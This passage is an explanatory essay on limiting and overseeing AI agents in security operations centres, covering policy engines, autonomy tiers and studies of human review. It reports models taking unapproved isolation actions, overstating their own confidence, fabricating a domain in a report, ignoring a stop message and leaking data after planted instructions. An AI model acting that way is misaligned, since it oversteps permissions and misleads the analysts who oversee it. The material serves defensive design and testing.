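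Adding a rule to a prompt can make a model break it more often. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models plan responses to 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC, choosing from five actions. The rules required approval to isolate or restore a machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed one of these two actions without approval in 36% of its plans when the rules were not in its prompt, and in 87% when they were. The same rules lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 54% to 47%. The models returned a list of actions, with no place to request approval, so some of these violations may have been suggestions that an analyst would have accepted.

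An ordinary program then checked the plans and removed all 466 unapproved actions. Removing them didn't reduce the plans' overlap with what analysts had done in the same incidents, but the counts indicate that it couldn't have, because analysts had taken none of those actions. The more useful finding is that the program applied the rules the same way to both models, whatever their prompts contained.

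*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies, which guide a model's behavior but don't guarantee it. They are still worth writing, because an agent that usually follows them will run into its limits less often.

### Sorting the travel agent's actions

An action's blast radius and reversibility help a company decide where it needs a limit. Blast radius is how much of the business the action could affect if it is wrong, and reversibility is whether somebody can restore the earlier state. The table applies both properties to the travel alert and adds two milder responses that many products offer: ending a login session and isolating a laptop.

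| Action | What a mistake could affect | Can somebody undo it? | A reasonable starting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the SIEM or EDR | Little, unless the data leaves through another tool | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Open or update a ticket | Colleagues who rely on it | Yes, in a minute | Allow, without outside addresses |
| Post to the team's chat | Staff who act on a wrong claim | Only by correcting it | Allow in the team's own channel |
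| End the Singapore session | One person, who has to log in again | Yes, by logging in | Allow, up to an hourly cap |
| Isolate the laptop | One person's work | Yes, apart from the lost time | Allow for ordinary laptops, ask for servers |
| Disable the account | One person and any program that uses the account | Yes, but not a missed payroll run | Ask a person |
| Close the alert | Everything an intruder can reach | Only if somebody notices | Ask a person, or require independent evidence |

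Disabling an account and closing an alert are both easy to reverse, but a wrongly closed alert can go unnoticed for much longer. The harm from a reversible action therefore depends on both what the action does and how long the mistake lasts.

The same operation can also have different effects on different targets. Disabling an intern's account inconveniences one person, while disabling the account that runs the nightly backups could leave the whole company without a recent copy of its data. A limit should therefore specify both the operation and the targets it covers.

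### Orange's reviewer agent

The telecom operator whose message format appears in the previous section has also published the limits on its agents. CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts much of the open-source software involved, identifies the operator as Orange. The system defends Orange's 5G core, the central part of its mobile network, and has five kinds of agent:

- The triage agent classifies security events and flags new patterns. A simpler statistical model first picks out unusual activity, so the language model sees only a small share of events.
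- The context agent retrieves information about equipment, network layout and past incidents.
- The detection engineering agent writes rules to catch new patterns, along with data for testing them.
- The response agent proposes ways to contain a threat and estimates each proposal's blast radius. At this stage it has only read access to the tools that would carry out the response.
- The reviewer agent decides what happens to a proposal.

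Suppose the triage agent finds a strange signal on a component that carries customer traffic. It asks the detection engineering agent for a rule and, at the same time, asks the response agent for a containment action. Both send their proposals to the reviewer. The reviewer's model sends the facts to Open Policy Agent (OPA) instead of judging whether the proposals are safe. OPA is a separate program that applies written rules and always returns the same decision for the same input. Orange keeps those rules under version control, and engineers review and test changes as they would for any other code.

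Each proposed action gets one of three verdicts: execute, reject, or escalate to an analyst. Escalated cases appear in the team's chat with the agents' full reasoning, and the analyst can approve them, dismiss them or investigate further. Actions on some systems, including identity stores and anything customer-facing, always require escalation. Under a strict reading of that rule, every request by the travel agent to disable an account might need a person, because the agent acts through the identity system.

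A second program, Kyverno, checks approved changes when they reach Kubernetes, the software that runs Orange's services. For example, if an agent tries to fix a connection problem by letting traffic in from anywhere, Kyverno can block the change even after the reviewer has approved it. A company with several vendors' products could use each product's permission settings as a similar second check.

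InfoQ reports that average times to detect and respond to incidents each fell by about 40%. The agents generated more than 80 detection rules, and the human time needed to write one fell from about three hours to fifteen minutes. These are the operator's internal measurements against its previous system. They don't show how well the limits work, because neither InfoQ nor CNCF reports how many actions the policy executed, rejected or escalated, or how many containments were mistakes. InfoQ describes a production system, while CNCF described it in June 2026 as still in development, with a rollout under way.

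### Working through the policy

The published policy defines blast radius as the share of customer traffic an action could affect if it goes wrong. Containment runs automatically only if the estimated blast radius is at most 0.2%, the confidence is at least 0.9, the action is reversible and the target isn't a sensitive element. The blast radius and confidence limits are looser for deploying a detection rule (0.5% and 0.7) and for changing a configuration (0.3% and 0.8). Orange keeps these numbers in a separate file, so the SOC can tighten a limit without rewriting the rules.

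For containment, the program checks whether the target is sensitive, then whether the blast radius is too large, and then whether the action meets every condition for running. If no check settles the case, the program escalates it.

| Estimated blast radius | Confidence | Reversible? | Sensitive element? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.93 | Yes | No | Execute |
| 0.15% | 0.85 | Yes | No | Escalate |
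| 0.15% | 0.93 | No | No | Escalate |
| 0.30% | 0.93 | Yes | No | Reject |
| 0.30% | 0.93 | Yes | Yes | Escalate |

In the last two rows, the program rejects an overly broad action on ordinary equipment but, strangely, sends the same action to an analyst if the equipment is sensitive. This happens because the program checks sensitivity first.

The fourth row also contradicts the policy's description. The InfoQ and CNCF texts both list an excessive blast radius as a reason to escalate, but the code rejects the action. If the only effective containment during a real attack would affect 0.3% of traffic, an analyst might well accept that disruption, but a rejection removes that choice. The published code doesn't show what happens after a rejection, and the rules Orange runs may differ from it. A safer rule would block the action and still send the case to a person.

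### When the inputs are wrong

The policy can also fail when its code works as written, because the agent that proposes an action estimates both the blast radius and its own confidence. If it estimates 0.15% for an action that would really affect 5% of traffic, and the other conditions hold, the program executes the action even though its true effect is 25 times the 0.2% limit. If traffic were spread evenly across 10 million customers, the limit would correspond to 20,000 of them, but the action would disrupt 500,000.

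Orange partly guards against this problem by having the reviewer, not the proposing agent, record whether a configuration change is valid. An agent shouldn't be able to certify its own change as safe. The same reasoning applies to the blast radius and the confidence, but the proposing agent supplies both.

There is evidence that agents judge their own success poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review proposed solutions to 100 programming tasks. Agents running on GPT-5.2 Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the solutions worked. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, but only 22% worked. Agents may be more accurate about security decisions, but a company would need evidence of that before treating a stated confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. Even if that number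 were accurate, one in ten containments at exactly that confidence would be wrong.

The blast radius is easier to measure independently. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a major cloud provider's network. Before a repair, the system checks which services and customers depend on the device, whether other equipment can take over, and whether repairs already under way could worsen the effect. It blocks any action whose predicted blast radius is above the limit and escalates it to a person. Malik, who works on Azure networking at Microsoft, reports that no automatic action exceeded its predicted blast radius. This is also an internal result, and the prediction can only be as accurate as the company's records of which systems depend on each other.

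A company using the travel agent would also need a different measure, because disabling an employee's account affects almost no customer traffic and would fall well below Orange's 0.2% limit. An ordinary program could instead look up in the identity system whether the account has administrator rights, check it against a list of accounts that run scheduled jobs, and count how many people would lose access. The agent shouldn't be able to edit any of those results.

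Small actions can also add up. In the published policy, each proposal gets its own verdict, with no running total. Twenty-five containments, each correctly estimated to affect 0.2% of traffic, could together affect 5%. Malik's system limits both how often agents act and how many devices they affect at once. For the travel agent, a cap of three automatic session endings an hour would limit the harm from a run of mistakes, or from an attacker's attempt to disrupt many employees. It would also slow the response to a real attack on fifty accounts, so reaching the cap should alert somebody who can raise it.

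### Testing the rules

A policy needs its own tests. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which proposes rules for agents' tool calls, warns that a program can consistently apply an incomplete policy. It recommends checking that tests exercise every rule, testing with scenarios that somebody else wrote, and using mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately break a rule to see whether any test fails. For Orange's policy, engineers might change the containment limit from 0.2% to 2%. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss a typo that made the same change.

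Other cases worth testing include an estimate of exactly 0.2%, which the published code allows, and an estimate of zero. A faulty program might supply zero when it has no estimate, and the policy would then treat the action as the safest possible. A test that compares the code with its written description would have found the mismatch over rejection and escalation.

Each rule also needs its own record of results, because an overall improvement can hide a rule that is usually wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four fixed checks in front of an airline customer-service agent running on GPT-4o mini. The share of tasks it completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. One check was right all 161 times it blocked a tool call, but another was right in only 5% of its blocks. In a SOC, a rule like the second would mostly stop legitimate responses, and analysts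 might switch off the whole set of rules to stop it.

Reddy and colleagues also let a call through if a check crashed. That is reasonable in an experiment where a faulty check could spoil the results. The safer default for a call that disables accounts is to stop the call and alert a person.

Writing these rules took longer than Orange expected. The code was short, but setting useful limits on blast radius took several rounds of work with the SOC. With hindsight, the system's designer would add a separate auditor to check whether each action had the effect its proposal predicted. That auditor could catch an estimated 0.15% that turned out to be 5%, but only after the action had started, so the company would still need a way to reverse the action quickly and suspend the agent's permission to repeat it.

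### Tiers of autonomy

A simpler scheme sorts actions into fixed tiers and avoids calculating a blast radius each time. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a system for finding intruders who move between machines with stolen credentials. It has three tiers:

1. Agents gather evidence, for example by querying the EDR, without approval.
2. Reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically once a "critic" agent has checked the reasoning.
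3. Irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as disconnecting a machine, require a person's approval.

The system tests each containment action on a simulated copy of the network before taking it, to check whether it would, for instance, cut off the only working DNS server, which computers need to find each other by name. Each proposed action also comes with a script for undoing it. An administrator can use a kill switch to return the whole system to rule-based logging in under a minute.

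These ideas are useful, but the second tier is weak because its critic is itself a language model, so the critic's approval isn't an action limit in the sense used here. A plausible cover story might mislead both the agent that proposes an action and the critic that checks it. Orange's separate rule program is stronger on this point, although its inputs need improvement.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the system may do alone. One part requires a person to approve every change to the infrastructure, but its description of the tiers allows reversible containment to run automatically. The paper also classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although administrators can normally reconnect one, so "high-stakes" would be a more accurate reason for requiring approval.

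The experiments don't settle what an agent may do without a person, because the trained decision system could only gather evidence in one of four ways or give a final verdict. It never chose a containment action. The reported median of 6.3 seconds runs from the first warning to a recommendation on the analyst's screen, so it excludes the time a person takes to approve the recommendation.

In Malik's five-level scheme, an agent's level depends on its record as well as on the type of action. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests actions. It can then progress to acting with approval, acting with review afterwards, and acting alone on approved kinds of incident. At the highest level, it can also refine its own procedures. If failures in one category rise above a set rate, the system automatically moves the agent down a level for that category. A SOC could let an agent end sessions alone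 after several good months while still requiring approval to disable accounts. An agent at the highest level should not be able to change its own limits.

### When waiting is the greater danger

The main objection to these limits is that attackers can act before a person approves a response. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average "breakout time", the time criminals take to move from the first compromised machine to another, at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organization in which the attacker's AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five password hashes from a central login server. All these figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells automated defenses, but the timings are a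 serious problem for a team that takes half an hour to approve a response.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that automated attacks have existed for decades and that preventing even the fastest ones doesn't require AI. If he is right, a company that needs a response within seconds can often use a fixed rule and keep the agent for cases that need investigation. The rule will also make mistakes, but engineers can read it and predict most of them.

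Canale simulated 73 attacks over two days to compare human review with automatic response. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic response cut the median to 8.9 minutes and reduced human reviews from 76 a day to 6, but it contained only 17 attacks. It took 16 actions a day, two of them against legitimate activity. A stricter confidence threshold reduced this to 14 actions a day, of which an average of 1.3 were against legitimate activity.

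The automatic policy in this simulation isolated the target immediately after a confident "malicious" verdict and closed the alert after a "benign" one. Closing real attacks probably explains much of the drop from 32 to 17, because those cases never reached a person. A company could instead let the agent contain threats quickly but send every proposed closure to an analyst. Canale didn't test this combination, which would need far more than six reviews a day but should keep much of the speed and miss fewer attacks.

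A simple calculation can help a company decide when an agent should act at once. Let *p* be the probability that the Singapore login is hostile, *L* the harm of acting against an innocent employee, and *D* the extra harm of waiting for a person if the login is hostile. Acting at once has the lower expected harm when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *D*).

If a wrongful action would do nine times as much harm as a delay, the agent should act only when *p* is above 0.9. If a delay would do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1. Orange's single confidence threshold for containment therefore makes sense only if the ratio of the two harms is roughly the same in every case, which seems unlikely.

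For the travel alert, the calculation favors starting with a mild action. Ending the Singapore session takes a minute of an innocent employee's time, so the agent can reasonably do it even on weak evidence. Disabling the account just before a payroll run has a much larger *L*. Ending the session first may also reduce *D*, because the intruder has to get in again. However, an intruder who has the password and can pass the second login check could return quickly, so the program could treat a second suspicious login as grounds for a temporary lock while the case goes to the top of an analyst's queue.

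The calculation still needs a reliable estimate of *p*, and the model's stated confidence isn't one. A company could estimate *p* from past cases, for example by counting how often logins from an unknown device without a second check turned out to be hostile. Until it has enough cases, it can limit automatic actions to mild ones.

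## Whether human review catches the agent's mistakes

Action limits send the riskier proposals to a person, which helps only if that person notices when the agent is wrong. Suppose the travel agent has misread the EDR's result and asks an analyst for permission to disable the account of an employee who never left Lyon. The analyst will see the VPN and refuse if they open the EDR record, but with forty more requests waiting, they may approve without checking it.

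### Approval, monitoring and sampling

A person can review an agent's work before, during or after it acts. With approval, the agent waits until an analyst agrees to a proposed action. With monitoring, it acts on its own while somebody watches and can stop it. With sampling, a reviewer later redoes some of its finished cases to check the agent's answers.

A human reviewer provides oversight only if they have the time, information and competence to judge the agent's work, and the authority to refuse it.

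| | Approval before an action | Monitoring with power to stop | Sampling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes for each proposal, with no penalty for being slow | Few enough agents to follow, and a stop that works before the harm spreads | Hours set aside, since a real check means redoing the investigation |
| Information | The exact action and target, and the tools' original results | A live view of actions, with a warning when they look unusual | The full trace of randomly chosen cases, including closed alerts |
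| Competence | Knowing what a normal login looks like at this company | Knowing how to stop the agent and undo its work | Enough experience to reach an independent verdict |
| Authority | Refusing without asking a manager | Suspending the agent at once | Reopening cases and tightening the agent's limits |

The stop control has to work outside the model, because an agent that has lost track of its instructions may ignore a message telling it to stop, as Summer Yue's email agent did. Sampling has to include alerts that the agent closed, because those include the attacks it missed. If one closure in 500 hides an attack and a reviewer reinvestigates 20 closures a day, the reviewer will find a missed attack every 25 days on average. Sampling can therefore reveal a pattern of mistakes, but usually too late to help with the first missed attack.

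Teams tend to move from approving an agent's actions toward monitoring them as they come to trust it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC where analysts came to intervene only when necessary, after an assistant called CyberAlly had proved accurate. This shift is reasonable if someone has measured the agent's accuracy, but trust can also grow because nobody has noticed the agent's mistakes.

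### What SOC practitioners fear

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, nine were security engineers, three tested defenses by attacking them, and six were managers or security chiefs. All had used LLMs. German public research funders and the company nicos AG supported the work.

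The video interviews averaged 79 minutes. Participants listed possible uses of LLMs, placed each on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: invented output, bias, declining performance, data leaks and over-reliance. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and recorded whether each claim came from experience or was a prediction.

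Participants in almost all the interviews gave over-reliance on LLMs the highest risk rating, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. They considered LLMs useful and feasible for writing reports and summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Earlier studies of security operations centers (SOCs) found analysts struggling with false alarms, but these participants worried more about missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A majority wanted LLMs to err toward false alarms and leave the final check to people, although that would give reviewers more to check.

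A SOC manager described how checks could lapse. People find that an LLM works in daily life, so they begin to trust it at work. They skip one review because it's easier, then another, and eventually the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. The researchers classed this as a prediction, but a few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output themselves.

Participants mostly blamed over-reliance on human factors, which Thurner and colleagues sort into seven. The last column gives invented examples from the travel alert.

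| Human factor | Effect on review | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | People who know less trust suggestions more | A new analyst doesn't know that the VPN runs through Singapore |
| Familiarization | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | An analyst has forgotten how to search the identity system |
| Normalization | Growing trust drifts into uncritical acceptance | After a hundred good verdicts, nobody opens the evidence |
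| Time pressure | Accepting the output becomes a shortcut | Forty requests are waiting |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people evaluate less critically | The request arrives at the end of a night shift |
| Presentation bias | A coherent explanation can persuade even when it's wrong | A tidy paragraph explains away an unknown device |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a shared decision | The analyst thinks of the lockout as the agent's decision |

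Some participants said that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's errors. This conflicts with the common view that LLMs help junior staff most, and it is a problem for any company that plans to give the approval queue to its newest analysts.

One of the analysts considered automated response too risky, while another feared delay more because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chiefs said the volume of alerts made automation essential, and one, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used an LLM application to triage impossible-travel alerts. They disagreed partly because they had different mistakes in mind, since unlocking accounts the next day fixes most wrongful lockouts but not wrongly closed alerts.

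The study measures what practitioners believe, which may differ from how well they review. Participants volunteered, often through the researchers' contacts, and most worked in Europe. They may have overstated how carefully they check. Presenting over-reliance as a risk may also have raised its rating, although participants had voiced many concerns before the researchers showed them the list. The models also changed a good deal over those sixteen months, so complaints about their technical ability will probably become outdated sooner than the seven human factors.

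### How much work approval takes

Suppose an agent sends people 300 proposals a day and each takes five minutes to review. That is 25 hours of work a day, or about 22 eight-hour shifts over a seven-day week. The ten-person SOC that the SANS Institute treats as typical has about 50 shifts a week, before leave and training.

Suppose 5% of the agent's 300 daily proposals are wrong, or 15 a day. If reviewers catch 70% of these errors, 4.5 a day get through. If they catch 30%, 10.5 get through. For *N* proposals, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the number of errors that get through is *Ne*(1 − *c*). The company can easily measure *N*, but *e* and *c* take more work to measure.

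Five minutes may be too little for a full investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports how long analysts at a university SOC took to close tickets with an agent's help. The median times for the three main users were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including the agent's running time and any interruptions. At those speeds, 300 cases would take between 38 and 103 hours. Simpler cases take less time. In a Microsoft trial described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), analysts spent about two minutes on each suspicious email. At that rate, 300 would take about 10 hours.

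A plain approval prompt is faster still. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the median decision with such a prompt took 16 seconds. At that speed, one analyst could clear all 300 proposals in under an hour and a half, which will tempt a short-staffed team. But participants who saw that prompt approved 55% of the requests they should have refused.

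### Experiments in which the AI is wrong

Bono's trial is the most direct evidence on security analysts, though Microsoft ran it to test its own phishing agent. Bono randomly divided 167 outside analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 real emails to classify. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. The third got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

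The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and added an explanation from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups did about equally badly (54% and 48% got it wrong, a difference that could be chance). The agent's false clearances therefore misled analysts more than its false alarms did. Some of the gap in missed attacks may come from the order of the queue, because the planted attack always sat among the twenty emails that the agent had cleared, while the unaided group saw its emails in random order.

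Bono concludes that people needn't review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. Skipping those emails accounts for most of the trial's headline result, in which analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But 54% of the analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still caught the attack, which would have been missed without review. Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples suggested that the agent caught roughly 80% of malicious emails. At that rate, it would clear 20 of every 100 malicious emails, and reviewers like those in the trial would catch about 11 of the 20. A company has to decide whether catching those 11 is worth the reviewers' time, and the answer will change as the agent improves.

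Banstola and colleagues, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, saw a similar pattern in live work. Six experienced analysts used the agent, which could only read data and draft reports, on 108 tickets. They disagreed with its verdict on a third of the tickets, so they weren't simply copying it, but nearly all their changes made the verdict less alarming. The published counts imply that they lowered 34 verdicts, raised two, and accepted all 38 that the agent had marked benign. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so we don't know whether any of those 38 were missed attacks.

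An analyst also caught a fabrication by asking where a suspicious domain in the agent's draft report had come from. The domain appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's results, and nothing in the draft set it apart from a real finding. The analysts sent the agent any follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

People outside security also approve many unwanted actions. Yan (2026) ran an independently funded experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve or reject each action approved 40% of the ones that went beyond the task. The rate falls to 32% if we exclude a phone call to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many may have wanted.

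Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark of Dropzone AI's product, found more favorable results. Analysts with the product finished simulated investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the study randomly assigned 148 participants and that Dropzone supported the project, though the Alliance, an industry group, says the company didn't influence the findings. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) notes that the benchmark covered escalated alerts where a person has to confirm a malicious finding. So it can't show whether analysts would notice an attack that the agent had dismissed.

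### Remedies for over-reliance

The best-supported remedy is to show reviewers the evidence without the agent's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with crowd workers who fact-checked cases where the AI had low confidence. Without help, the workers were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Showing them only the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised the first figure to 79.3% and did not lower the second, which was 64.0%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

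Once the same pool of workers had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. SOC analysts are practiced reviewers, so the early result may not apply to them.

For the travel alert, the reviewer could review the sign-in record, the EDR result and the device history, and choose a verdict before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Deciding first takes longer, and the agent still chooses which evidence to show. If the agent never queried the EDR, the reviewer may not notice, so the screen should list the expected checks and mark any missing ones.

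The evidence should also come straight from the tools, since text planted in a log can make an agent's summary leave out an attack. The university analysts were reluctant to use the agent's reports until it attached screenshots of the original lookup pages, which its text-only model couldn't have made up. They used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks, and on 105 after the change.

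Explanations are a less reliable safeguard. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), Rajhans, a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students triage simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time with only a confidence score and 82% when they could also open a short rationale. But novices tended to accept fluent explanations uncritically, and the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was wrong.

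**Planting known errors.** A company can use Bono's method to measure its own reviewers. For example, it could take an old case in which a session really was stolen, attach a "benign" verdict with the explanation from a case that really was VPN use, and put it in the queue. The trace should mark the case as a test, but the reviewer shouldn't see the mark, and approving the case must not trigger a real action. If reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 83%. A team that plants two errors a week needs about three and a half months to plant 30. Planting them much more often would shorten this but might make reviewers unusually alert. A reviewer who refused every proposal would catch every planted error, so the company should also record how often reviewers refuse good proposals.

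**Requiring a reason.** Having to justify an approval might help for the same reason as deciding first, because the reviewer has to think about the case, but Bono, Hossain, Jain and Yan didn't test this. If the form only has an empty text box, reviewers will soon type "looks fine" or paste a sentence from the agent's own explanation. A specific question, such as "Which device did the Singapore login come from?", is harder to answer without looking.

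**Reserving review for high-impact actions.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person, so that people don't start approving by reflex. In the illustrative workload, suppose this cuts the 300 daily proposals needing review to 60, which take 5 hours at five minutes each. If 5% of the proposals in both groups are wrong, 12 errors a day go through unchecked among the other 240, and reviewers with a 70% catch rate miss another 0.9 among the 60. That is almost three times as many errors as they would miss if they reviewed everything at the same catch rate. Skipping review makes sense if those 240 are ticket updates and ended sessions, but not if they include closed alerts.

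Fewer prompts may not make people more careful, either. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model had approved the routine actions, and the group approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task. A third group set its own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts, only for the kinds of action its members had chosen to decide case by case. It still approved 67% of the actions beyond the task that reached it. Cutting prompts saves time, but the company still has to check how reviewers use that time.

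### One-click approval in chat

Many teams would like to approve an agent's actions in the chat channel they already use. The agent might post "Disable this account? Suspicious login from Singapore, confidence 94%" with two buttons, "Approve" and "Deny". An analyst can answer from a phone in seconds, which helps when an intruder may reach a second machine within half an hour.

Oversight requires time, competence, the authority to refuse, and information. An analyst who sees only an agent's approval request may have the first three but lacks the information. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. After reading planted instructions, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so somebody who sees only the request has no reason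 to refuse.

In an experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers approved 55% of forbidden requests when they saw a plain prompt and 43% when it also showed the exact details of the call. They approved 32.5% when they saw a full log with the user's original instruction, and 24.2% when the screen stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, though the difference between these last two rates could be chance. Half of the requests were forbidden, far more than a SOC would expect, and people may look less carefully when bad requests are rare. The paper names no funder.

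In a separate test without people, the program that tracked where each file's contents came from could block actions itself. With blocking on, one agent carried out 6 forbidden actions in 120 runs instead of 52, while the legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. Where software can reliably detect a violation, it makes sense to block the action without asking an analyst to approve it.

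Quick approval is common even among people with security skills. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that users took a median of 14 seconds to approve or execute an AI's suggestion. That isn't enough time to compare a sign-in record, an EDR result and a device history, though some of those approvals were surely sound, since an expert can recognize a good next step at a glance.

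One click is therefore reasonable for ending the Singapore session, which delays an innocent employee by a minute. For disabling the account, the button should open a page with the original evidence, the exact account and any scheduled jobs that depend on it. The page should also let the analyst edit the action before approving it, for example by changing "disable the account" to "end the session". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes interfaces that allow such edits. The approval should cover only the action on the page and expire if the details change. It should also require a fresh login check, because an intruder may control an analyst's chat account. If nobody answers, the request should go to a named person on call, since in a busy channel everyone may assume somebody else has looked.

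Chat approvals also leave a misleading record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A thousand clicks on "Approve" therefore don't prove that the agent can be trusted to disable accounts alone. Before giving the agent more freedom, the company should have somebody investigate a random sample of the approved cases again without seeing the agent's verdict.

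## Testing an agent that no vendor has tested

Planted errors show how many of an agent's mistakes the reviewers catch, but not how many it makes. No vendor can supply that second number for an in-house agent, so the company has to measure it, preferably before the agent can close an alert or lock anyone out.

### What a test has to check

The verdict is the easiest thing to check, but a correct verdict doesn't show that the agent investigated the alert. If most impossible-travel alerts are harmless, an agent that never opens the EDR record will usually be right when it calls one harmless. SANS warns that leading agents now return correct answers without reading the logs. A test therefore also has to check which tools the agent called, whether the results support its verdict, and what actions it took.

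Elastic has published a detailed method for testing a security agent, which it uses to compare models for its own. It plants a simulated intrusion in a live copy of its software and gives every model the same 21 requests. A harmless file that antivirus products always flag stands in for the malware, so the correct answer never changes. The judges see every tool call but not the model's name. Elastic counts crashes and timeouts separately from wrong answers. A plausible answer without the necessary tool calls gets at most 6 points out of 10. If a company is deciding whether an agent may close alerts, its test should be stricter and fail any closure made without those calls.

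A set of tests for the travel alert might start with these cases:

| Case | Right verdict | Route the trace should show | Acceptable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop is in Lyon and its VPN runs through Singapore | Harmless | Sign-in record, EDR result, list of VPN addresses | Propose closing the alert |
| An intruder uses a stolen session on an unknown device | Attack | Sign-in record, device history | End the session and propose disabling the account |
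| The same attack, but the EDR times out | Attack or unresolved | A retry, then a note that the call failed | End the session and send the case to a person |
| The same attack, but the EDR search finds nothing | Attack or unresolved | A check that the search covered the right laptop and time | Anything except closing the alert |
| The same attack, but the new device is named "approved by IT" | Attack | A search for the approval in the ticketing system | End the session and report the suspicious name |
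| The same attack on an administrator's account | Attack | Sign-in record, account's role | Ask a person, with the gateway refusing any direct attempt |

Empty results need particular attention. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts in a live SIEM. Of those alerts, 225 belonged to an attack. In one design, the model reads each search result before choosing the next search. It dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records, but 99% when none did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, perhaps because the agent looked at the wrong hour or misspelled the laptop's name. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attack alerts came from investigations that retrieved no records.

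Failed calls can be just as misleading. Corelight, which sells network monitoring products, found that some of its early AI workflows failed partway through, recovered and still returned an answer. The program around the model should label a failed call differently from an empty result, and the tests should confirm that the agent doesn't treat either as evidence that a login was innocent.

The company can test how the agent handles hostile text with a method from *StateFence* (2026), which starts with a clean case and makes hostile versions of it. The planted text in these versions is explicit, disguised, spread over several steps or persistent. Because the rest of the case stays the same, a changed verdict is probably due to the planted text. The company should run the clean case and each hostile version several times, since a model's answer can also change by chance.

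### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts from its security team's triage agents rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. At 60%, analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong paragraph took longer than working the alert themselves.

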